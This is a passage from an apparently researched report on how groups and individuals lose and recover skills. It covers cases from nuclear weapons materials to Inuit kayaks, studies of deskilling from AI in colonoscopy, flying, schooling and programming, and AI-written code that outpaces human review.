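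Their evidence, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), starts with the first designers, who badly misjudged the job. They already understood most of the physics, and the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, in autumn 1942, allowed for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some were there because the laboratory had also taken on plutonium purification, but many were solving engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be easy.

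Copying the atomic bomb was hard too. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by two sociologists, describes how a spy gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in June 1945. Soviet physicists, who were among the best in Europe, still needed four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. These comparisons are rough. The Soviets also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so relearning the design accounts for only part of the four years.

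MacKenzie and Spinardi list three reasons not to overstate the argument. People who know something is possible will keep trying after they fail. They can borrow skills from neighbouring fields, such as civilian nuclear power. They may also settle for something much cruder than the original. All three would help people recover almost any lost skill.

A loss can also stay hidden while nobody tests the skill. When the United States stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958, some senior designers left, and the younger ones came to trust computer calculations they could not check against an explosion. After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons, according to MacKenzie.

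By the 1990s, the weapons laboratories were worried enough about losing knowledge to start recording it. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported on their Knowledge Preservation Project, an archive of bomb-making knowledge that scientists thought the country would need within ten or twenty years. The government tried to revive one lost process much sooner than the scientists expected.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, then closed the plant and dismantled nearly all of it. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the warheads, decided to make Fogbank again for an ageing submarine warhead. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff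 who knew it had retired or left.

The agency had foreseen the danger and planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process. Until then it would practise in a small pilot plant that had survived, and it would also consider a substitute for Fogbank. But the new plant opened a year late, and the pilot work stopped for a year in 2003 when the agency moved the money to other weapons. The agency had dropped the substitute almost at once, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again, although in its own review of an earlier refurbishment it had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

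In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the overrun at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready. The full cost of recovering the skill was higher, because those figures exclude the new plant.

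Staff reconstructed the process from historical records, but the Fogbank they made was purer than the original, according to a Los Alamos laboratory account summarised in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That’s So Secret Nobody Can*. The warhead needed the missing impurity, so they had to change the process to put it back. The first makers probably had no reason to record that it was needed, because it was always present with their methods.

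The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In a reply published in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the closure of the plant and conceded only that retirements had made rebuilding harder. The Center thought the audit showed bad management, not missing expertise. This is partly right, since the new plant opened a year late and the warhead was also a year late. But the original plan had already set aside two years for relearning, so good management would have prevented the year's delay without removing the need to relearn.

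The agency drew on the rest of the American weapons complex and on private companies, with no help from other countries. It was making usable Fogbank by spring 2008, about eight years after deciding to restart production. Meanwhile, the Navy kept its old warheads in service by replacing their ageing parts.

### The Astute submarines

Britain lost much of its ability to design nuclear submarines without anyone deciding to give it up. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness designed the Vanguard class in the 1980s, then had no comparable design to work on for years. After the Cold War the shipyard cut most of its workforce, and the Ministry of Defence reduced its own engineering staff and gave the contractor more technical responsibility. When the ministry ordered the Astute class in 1997, many of the people who had designed the Vanguards had gone. The ministry asked RAND, a research organisation,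 to draw lessons from the project, and RAND's *Learning from Experience* (2011) describes what happened.

By 2002 the project was in serious trouble. The yard had little experience with the 3D computer design it was using for the submarine, and it was short of people who could have spotted mistakes early. It got help from Electric Boat, an American shipbuilder that had kept designing submarines because the US Navy kept ordering them. Electric Boat supplied experienced designers and managers, and one of its employees eventually ran the project at Barrow.

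The ministry added about £430 million to the contract in 2003, and the contractor, BAE Systems, absorbed another £250 million. In 2009, a parliamentary committee calculated that the first three boats would cost about £1.35 billion more than planned. HMS Astute joined the navy in 2010, roughly five years late. Lost skills explain only part of the delay and extra cost, because the ministry and the contractor had also underestimated the risks from the start.

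Britain was lucky to have the United States as an ally, which has shared submarine technology with it since the late 1950s and shares it with almost no other country. A country without such an ally would have had to let its designers learn from the flaws in their own submarines.

### An accounting firm without its software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes a loss on a much smaller scale. An accounting firm had long used a program to manage fixed assets, the buildings and machines whose value a company writes down year by year. The program worked well, but the firm stopped using it. Its accountants then discovered that they no longer properly understood work they were supposed to be experts in.

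A later paper on the firm, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), explains why nobody had noticed. Because the program was reliable, the accountants paid less attention to what it did, put less effort into keeping up their own knowledge, and checked its results less carefully. Their managers were equally relaxed because the accounts kept coming out right, and each lapse made the others harder to detect.

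The accountants had to relearn the tasks and do by hand some of what the program had done. They could learn from tax rules and textbooks that still explained the calculations, and from accountants at other firms who still did them. The researchers relied mainly on interviews and had no measurements of skill from before the program arrived, so they could show how the loss was discovered but not how large it was. Frimpong (2026) cites the case in *AI Debris* to argue that organisations wrongly expect human ability to return by itself once they remove an AI system.

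### The Polar Inuit

The Polar Inuit (Inughuit) of northwestern Greenland numbered a few hundred at most in the early nineteenth century and had no contact with other Inuit. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich recount in *The Cultural Niche* (2011) that an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people, who knew how to make the group's most complicated equipment. The survivors were left without kayaks, bows and arrows, or the fishing spears other Inuit used. They also stopped building the long entrance tunnels that keep heat inside a snow house. They could no longer hunt caribou or catch fish effectively, and their numbers fell.

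About forty years after the Polar Inuit lost the kayak and the bow, a party of Inuit migrants from Baffin Island reached them and showed them how to make both again. The Polar Inuit took them up quickly, although they had apparently been unable to recreate either for a generation. In the meantime, they had gone hungry for decades.

Some of this case is uncertain. The explorer John Ross, who met the Polar Inuit in 1818, reported that they had no boats, so they may have lost the kayak well before the epidemic. Wood was scarce, and in colder decades the sea was open for less of the year, which would have made kayaks less useful. They may have stopped making kayaks for these reasons and then forgotten how, in which case the epidemic did not cause the loss. The recovery is better documented than the loss because more outsiders were visiting by then and the migrants' descendants remembered it.

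### Tasmania and the size of the group

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and ate a lot of fish, but stopped doing both around four thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than Aboriginal people on the mainland. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich proposed that the Tasmanian population was too small to keep up the harder skills.

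In his model, each new generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners end up worse than the person they copy, but a few are lucky or inventive and end up better. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. If *N* is the number of learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Here α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much the copies vary. Skill holds steady when this expression is zero, which happens when *N* = e^(α/β − 0.577). With made-up α/β values of 5 for making a digging stick, 7 for a fish trap and 9 for a seagoing canoe, the group would need about 83 learners to maintain the skill of making the digging stick, 616 for the fish trap and 4,550 for the canoe. Estimates of the Tasmanian population before colonisation are often around 4,000, so by these numbers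 Tasmanians would have kept the skills for making the digging stick and the fish trap and slowly lost those for the canoe.

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that Tasmanians may have had simple tools because they needed nothing more complex. On this view, they gave up fish because hunting seals and gathering shellfish were better uses of their time, so the loss of fishing is poor evidence that they were unable to keep the skill. Krist Vaesen and colleagues, in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), disputed the assumption that everyone can find and copy the most skilled person. Children in small societies learn a great deal from their parents, and in a model where they learn only from their parents, group size matters much less.

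Some experiments support Henrich's mechanism. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2 to 16 people learn to design an arrowhead and a fishing net in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at preserving the more complicated design. But an afternoon's game is weak evidence about what happened on an island over four thousand years. Nobody knows whether Tasmanians could have recovered the older skills, because British colonists killed or displaced most of them within a few decades of settling the island in 1803. Descendants of the survivors still live there.

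If Henrich is right, a large population protects a skill only if many people practise it. Suppose AI reduces the number of people learning to build canoes from 100,000 to 100. Even in a country of fifty million, the group learning the skill would then be much smaller than the Tasmanian population Henrich studied. Books would slow the decline, but Henrich's model leaves them out.

### Recovering a skill without a teacher

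Groups can recover a lost skill even when nobody else still has it. Fogbank's makers did so with records, a pilot plant and a few remaining experienced workers at best. By contrast, Electric Boat, the accounting profession and the Baffin Island migrants had all kept practising what others had lost.

Smiths in the Middle East and India made patterned blades from Damascus steel for centuries but had stopped by about 1900. In the 1980s and 1990s, the metallurgist John Verhoeven and the bladesmith Alfred Pendray worked out how to reproduce the pattern by analysing old blades and forging new ones. They concluded that it depended on tiny amounts of impurities in the ore, especially vanadium, which the original smiths could not have known about. They thought the skill was lost because the mines supplying the right ore ran out, so smiths who did exactly what their teachers had done got steel without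 the pattern.

Archaeologists have also taught themselves to make stone tools like those of the Old Stone Age. MacKenzie points out that nobody can be sure they use the original technique, because they may have invented a new one that produces similar tools. For someone who wants to end a dependence, this hardly matters as long as the tools work.

These groups had four advantages that the Polar Inuit lacked. They had examples of the finished product to compare with their own attempts, they could tell fairly quickly whether an attempt had worked, and they could withstand years of failure. Most importantly, they were already good at something close to the lost skill. Chemists and engineers rebuilt the Fogbank process, and Pendray had been forging blades for years before he made Damascus steel.

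### If everyone delegated at once

A world in which AI did nearly all skilled work would have no outside firm like Electric Boat whose staff still had the missing skills. It would also have few people with related skills, so recovering a process the way Fogbank was recovered would be much slower. To rebuild a difficult chemical process, people would first have to relearn how to teach chemistry, then train chemists. An AI system could do some of this teaching, if people trusted it and were still willing to use it. Huge numbers of records and finished products would survive, but in the cases where people recovered a skill from records or old examples alone, they already knew enough to understand them.

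*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) examines how governments could make it as hard as possible to rebuild nuclear weapons after giving them up. Besides removing materials, they would let the necessary skills, institutions and tacit knowledge decay. Worldwide delegation to AI could cause the same losses in accountancy or bridge-building without anybody intending it.

Lost skills would be easier to recover if even a few groups kept practising them. The small Baffin Island party was enough to restore several skills to a whole people. A country or religious community that refused AI for some trades could do the same for everyone else, if it practised those trades at a useful level and was willing to teach them. But people had practised every skill described here before they lost it, so these cases can't show whether anyone could take over work that only a superintelligent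 AI had ever done.

These cases are also a biased sample. When a skill disappears along with the people who had it, nobody is left to report the loss, and archaeologists who find that a tool has vanished often can't tell whether its makers forgot how to make it or stopped wanting it. People who recover a skill, by contrast, are proud of it and write articles about it. Organisations also have little reason to study what happens to them after they withdraw a system. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring program that was biased against women, and Frimpong notes that reporters described the bias in detail, while nobody has published an account of how three years of exposure to the program affected the recruiters' judgement.

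Some of the bias makes recovery look harder than it is. Congress's auditors examined Fogbank because it was late and over budget, and a factory that relearned an old process in a month would not have been audited. To estimate how often groups recover lost skills, researchers would have to choose a set of skills before knowing which would disappear, then follow them for decades.

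## Studies of individuals who lose skills to automation

A person who loses a skill must relearn it, whereas a firm can sometimes hire someone who still has it. Researchers have begun to measure such losses by giving people an AI tool and later testing them without it. News reports tend to describe any poor result on these tests as deskilling, although a poor result could mean three different things.

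Suppose a taxi driver has used satellite navigation for a year, and one night it fails. She is slower without it, but she may still know the city as well as she did before she bought it. If she gets lost on routes she once knew, and still gets lost after a week of driving without the device, she has lost some of her skill. Her nephew, who has used navigation since his first day at work, may get just as lost, but he never knew the routes, a problem medical educators call never-skilling.

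Researchers can't tell whether the driver has lost skill unless they know how well she drove before she had the device and give her time to readjust. They need to compare her nephew with beginners who learned without it to find out what he failed to learn. The driver may only need practice to reverse her dependence, but someone has to teach her nephew from the beginning.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

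The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Patients whose doctors find adenomas more often are less likely to develop cancer later, so hospitals measure a doctor's skill by the detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds an adenoma. AI systems help by drawing a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth.

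*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed an AI system at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after installation. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

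Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, the doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

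But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free time to see more people from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than before AI was introduced. That difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if the patients or the working conditions had changed.

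The Stanford gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025) also pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. She thought it unclear whether the on-off schedule had assigned all of the later patients.

The fall in detection rates also varied between doctors and centres. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. Rates fell most at the centres where they were initially highest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per patient hardly changed.

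In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the study's result but disputed what it meant. They suggested that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may turn their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel. They called this "skill reallocation" and thought it dangerous only if hospitals failed to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that trials would have to show whether the effect was real.

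The study also did not test whether the doctors' performance recovered after they stopped using AI, as they were still using it on other days. They may have lost some ability to recognise adenomas, or they may only have become used to waiting for the AI's box to appear, a habit they might have dropped within days.

### Norwegian doctors after the AI was removed

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in all. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

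| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Afterwards they seemed to do slightly better than at the start, but the difference almost vanished when the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. The experienced doctors' performance hardly changed. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the AI to leave the doctors more skilled, but found neither a lasting gain nor a lasting loss.

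One suggested explanation for both results is that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may have been real but temporary, disappearing once doctors stop using AI. But the Norwegian doctors worked only with AI during the second phase, so nobody knows whether they lost some unaided skill and later regained it, or never lost any.

The trial could also have missed a modest loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. They had also been learning the job for more than a year by then, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss caused by the AI.

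A three-year Japanese study also found no decline in unaided detection. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, noted that examinations without AI had found more large adenomas than those with AI, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. If so, what doctors notice could change for the worse even while their detection rate stays steady.

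*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, that directly tested whether clinicians lose skill after using AI.

### Pilots and the autopilot

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

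Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. People who pay attention while a machine works may therefore keep more of their skill, although the less attentive pilots could have been weaker to begin with. Casner and colleagues had no record of how well the pilots reasoned before they flew automated aircraft, so they could not measure how much skill any of them had lost.

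Even hand-flying gets worse without practice, though detecting the decline takes fine measurement. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, kept to the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that veteran pilots cannot rely on hours they flew years ago.

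### People who learn with AI

The Polish doctors and the airline pilots had all mastered their work before automation took over part of it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested people who were still learning. They ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). In four 90-minute sessions, the students practised mathematics and then took a test without help. One group practised with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a version that gave hints but not the answer, and the rest practised without AI.

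Students with the ordinary version solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than those without AI but scored 17 percent lower on the test, KQED reported in *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Students with the tutoring version solved 127 percent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had practised alone. The hints therefore prevented the harm but didn't help students learn more. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the students who used AI also overestimated what they had learned, so they had little reason to change how they studied.

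The students were learning the material for the first time, so they hadn't lost any mathematical skills. The trial is evidence of never-skilling over a few hours of lessons. The researchers did not then teach the weaker group without AI to see how quickly it would catch up.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among programmers. In their experiment, which Anthropic published, 52 developers completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, the group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need to check an AI's code. The typical developer took about 19.5 minutes to finish the tasks with AI and 23 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

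*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) recounts that the developers who asked the AI to explain things still understood the library, while those who had it write or fix their code scored far lower. The developers chose how to use the AI, so the curious ones might have learned more anyway.

Other studies have found that people who used AI did better after losing it:

- Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the others in 30.3 percent.
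- Four law professors at the University of Minnesota gave about 100 students a series of legal tasks, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Students who used AI to summarise the law at the start later applied it better without AI than the control group did. The professors had predicted the opposite, as their abstract, reprinted by Centennial Man (2026), acknowledges.
- David Autor and colleagues gave some of 133 patent lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months. The newsletter The Signal reports that these lawyers then outscored the others by 0.32 standard deviations on a task without AI.

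These results are encouraging but limited. The training study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so the difference between the doctors could simply be one of talent. The law students worked on a single project. In the patent study, the advantage came from the senior lawyers. Juniors with AI did no better on average than juniors without it, but more of them did very well and more did very badly. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the researchers made the group with AI twice as large as the control group partly to help Google win users for the product.

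Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the AI leaves people to do. When an AI draws a box around a polyp, it shows a trainee what she missed while she is still steering the camera and examining the bowel herself. When an AI solves an equation for a student, the student has nothing left to practise. Experience also seems to matter. A senior lawyer can compare an AI's draft with hundreds she has written, while a beginner may not know which parts of it are good.

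People can also pick up skills from an AI assistant without studying. Yao reports that Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that when a call-centre assistant broke down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, presumably because they had learned some of its better answers.

Yao also looked for never-skilling over several years in the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Yao could not see who used AI, so relied on signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT appeared, users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. Users one standard deviation higher on these signs gained about 18 fewer rating points, a shortfall of roughly 6 percent of the average gain.

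This pattern did not hold clearly among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among those who had joined Codeforces in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a larger shift toward AI-style practice was associated with higher team scores. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, exclude people who let AI do their practice for them. But people who qualify for elite contests are unusual in many ways, and a contest can select skilled people without making anyone more skilled.

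Such losses are easy to miss in ordinary work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' usage records show what people accomplish with AI but not what they are learning. Two junior programmers can submit the same code even if only one of them understands it, and their employer may not discover the difference until the AI is unavailable.

### Relearning what one once knew

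Far fewer researchers have studied how people get a skill back after relying on AI, but psychologists have studied relearning since the nineteenth century. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then learned the same lists again. In 1885 he reported that relearning took less time, even when he had forgotten most of a list. Psychologists call the time gained "savings". If *T*₁ is the time someone needs to learn something at first and *T*₂ is the time needed to relearn it, then

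savings = (*T*₁ − *T*₂) / *T*₁.

Ebbinghaus's savings were about 34 percent after a day and 21 percent after a month. A list that had first taken him ten minutes to learn would therefore take about eight minutes to relearn a month later. He tested only himself, and nonsense syllables are much easier to forget than a trade. In 2002, Lynne Hansen and colleagues reported savings in former missionaries, who could relearn forgotten Japanese and Korean words more easily than they could learn new ones, in some cases decades after coming home.

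The models of skill loss describe a person's skill with a single number, so a surgeon who has forgotten nearly everything relearns at the same speed as a student who knows equally little. Real people who retain some benefit from earlier learning should recover faster than that, which is a reason to doubt the models on this point.

Skills that involve continuous movement can last especially well. Edwin Fleishman and James Parker (1962) trained people over several weeks on a device that simulated steering an aircraft toward a target. After gaps of up to two years, the people they retested had lost very little skill and regained what they had lost within the first few minutes of practice.

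Other skills fade much faster. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Winfred Arthur and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of 53 studies. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by an average of 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92 percent of people who had just finished training. Performance declined less on physical tasks than on mental ones, and less on tasks that call for speed than on those that call for accuracy.

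This agrees with what Casner found among pilots and with a 1971 experiment in which Richard Mengelkoch and colleagues taught beginners to fly a simulator on instruments and tested them four months later. The beginners had forgotten more of the procedures than of how to control the aircraft. Much of the work that people delegate to AI is mental and requires accuracy, so it is more like following procedures than controlling an aircraft.

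People who do badly on their first attempt after a break can still relearn a skill quickly, as studies of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) show. Hospital staff often do CPR badly within months of a course. In a children's intensive care unit, Dana Niles and colleagues (2009) gave staff a training dummy that provides feedback and timed how long 20 of them needed to do CPR correctly for 30 seconds. Those who practised at least twice a month typically needed 21 seconds. Those who practised less often were rustier, but typically needed only 67 seconds.

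CPR is a short routine with clear standards, and a training dummy immediately shows people their mistakes. A doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas gets no such feedback, because nobody tells her about the ones she missed. She could take much longer to relearn the skill, or might not realise that she needs to.

People who were once well trained seem able to recover a skill after months of disuse, especially if they can practise with good feedback. The evidence on longer periods is mostly about other kinds of skill, and none of the studies of relearning involved experienced people who had delegated a mental task to AI for years. Someone who supervises an AI still sees the work every day, which may help her remember it. But if she approves results without thinking about them, she may also learn habits that she later has to unlearn.

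### Practice without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, so that doctors keep practising their skills. They also recommend tracking doctors' results with and without AI separately. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov proposed similar sessions for trainees, so that they learn to search the bowel themselves.

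Aviation regulators already use regular practice to maintain pilots' skills. US rules require pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days before carrying passengers, and in 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let their pilots fly by hand more often. Such practice also lets pilots discover that they have lost a skill before they need it in an emergency.

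The best evidence that frequent practice preserves a skill comes from a trial of CPR practice. Robert Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to practise every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58 percent of those who practised monthly performed excellent CPR, compared with 26 percent of those who practised every three months, 21 percent every six months and 15 percent once a year. But only 26 people completed the monthly schedule, compared with 46 to 48 in each of the other groups, so the monthly result may be higher because less diligent participants dropped out.

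The evidence for AI-free practice is weaker. The Polish doctors were already performing many examinations without AI after it was installed: 648 of 1,382, or 47 percent. If the AI caused their decline, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. If something else caused the decline, the study gives hospitals no reason to schedule AI-free practice. Perhaps unaided work preserves skill only when people find out what they got wrong. A hospital could arrange this by having doctors search recorded colonoscopies and then showing them what they missed.

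Practicing on recordings would also avoid an ethical problem. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, patients who come on a day when the doctor practices without it receive worse care so that the doctor can stay skilled. The better the AI, the greater this harm would be. With a superintelligent AI, hospitals might allow practice only on recordings and simulators, and nobody knows how well that would prepare a doctor to work alone.

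### When nobody remembers the skill

Savings in relearning can help only people who once had the skill. The Turkish students would have to learn the mathematics they missed as beginners, and a doctor who had always followed the boxes on the screen would have to learn to work without them. Given teachers, suitable work to practise on, and time, they would not necessarily find this harder than earlier beginners did. But they would need years, whereas a lapsed expert might need weeks or months.

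A profession could lose a skill within the length of one career. If everyone works for 40 years, the same number of people join and retire each year, and newcomers from some date onward learn nothing they can do without AI, then after ten years a quarter of the profession would never have had the skill. After 20 years it would be half, and after 40 years everyone. Average skill would be higher if the AI also taught newcomers to work without it, and lower if older members had stopped practising.

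A profession's older members would matter out of proportion to their number, because they could relearn quickly and then teach the others. If the profession decided to give up AI after 15 years, it would still have many such people at work. After 35 years it would have only a few, all close to retirement, who might not have done the work themselves since their twenties.

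## Code, chips and proofs made by AI, and who can check them

People can keep all their skills and still be unable to do without AI if they rely on things that AI made and nobody else understands. How serious this is depends on what they can still do with those things. In a block of flats, for example, residents can operate the lift by pressing a button, and a technician can repair it. An inspector can audit it, which means checking whether it is safe and works as it should, for instance by loading it with weights to see whether the brake holds. She may not know how to build a lift, which only the manufacturer can do.

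Someone who can operate a system but not repair it needs help when something breaks. If she can't audit it either, she may not notice that anything is wrong. People need to be able to rebuild a system if it can't be repaired, or if they want to replace it with one they understand.

A building can also make healthy people dependent on a lift. Few people would live on the fortieth floor if they had to take the stairs, and nobody would have built a fortieth floor without lifts. The X-29, an experimental aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew in the 1980s, is a more extreme case. It was so unstable that even its highly skilled test pilots could not have flown it without its computers, which had to adjust the controls up to 40 times a second.

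Suppose a power company uses AI to balance a million household batteries second by second, and closes the large power stations that used to keep the grid steady. Even if its engineers remember how to run the old grid, they would have to rebuild a grid slow enough for people to control before they could manage without AI.

Nobody has documented any critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, water supply or payment system, that people can no longer maintain without AI. The available evidence is about software, chips and mathematical proofs, and people can still do much of the checking in all three.

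### How much code AI writes

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's share was more than 80 percent in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The companies measured these shares themselves, and all three sell AI that writes code.

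The shares don't measure how well people know the code. An engineer may plan a program in detail and read every line that AI writes for her, or she may describe the result she wants and read none of the code. But reading it all would now take much more work. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If AI wrote 80 percent of it, the AI-written part was more than six times the typical engineer's total daily output in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but anyone checking the code still has to read the extra lines, even if they accomplish little.

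Some employees of AI companies say they no longer keep up with the work AI does for them. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". Nobody knows how typical these remarks are.

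### When people can't review everything

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a set of edits that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling finished pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by the end AI had written about 90 percent of them. The researchers also compared developers with colleagues in the same month, and from this they more cautiously attribute a gain of about 50 percent to AI.

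The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

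Because the total had tripled, people were still reviewing more pull requests than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99 (32 percent of 310).

Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and soon after adding AI-written code, they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they did not measure how many defects the code contained or how easy it would be to maintain, and a program that works today may still be very hard to change in five years.

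The pattern also appears in open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made to such projects by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. Among these changes, those from people who knew little of the project's code got less scrutiny than those from its core members, while the reverse was true when people worked without AI.

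### A million lines in eleven days

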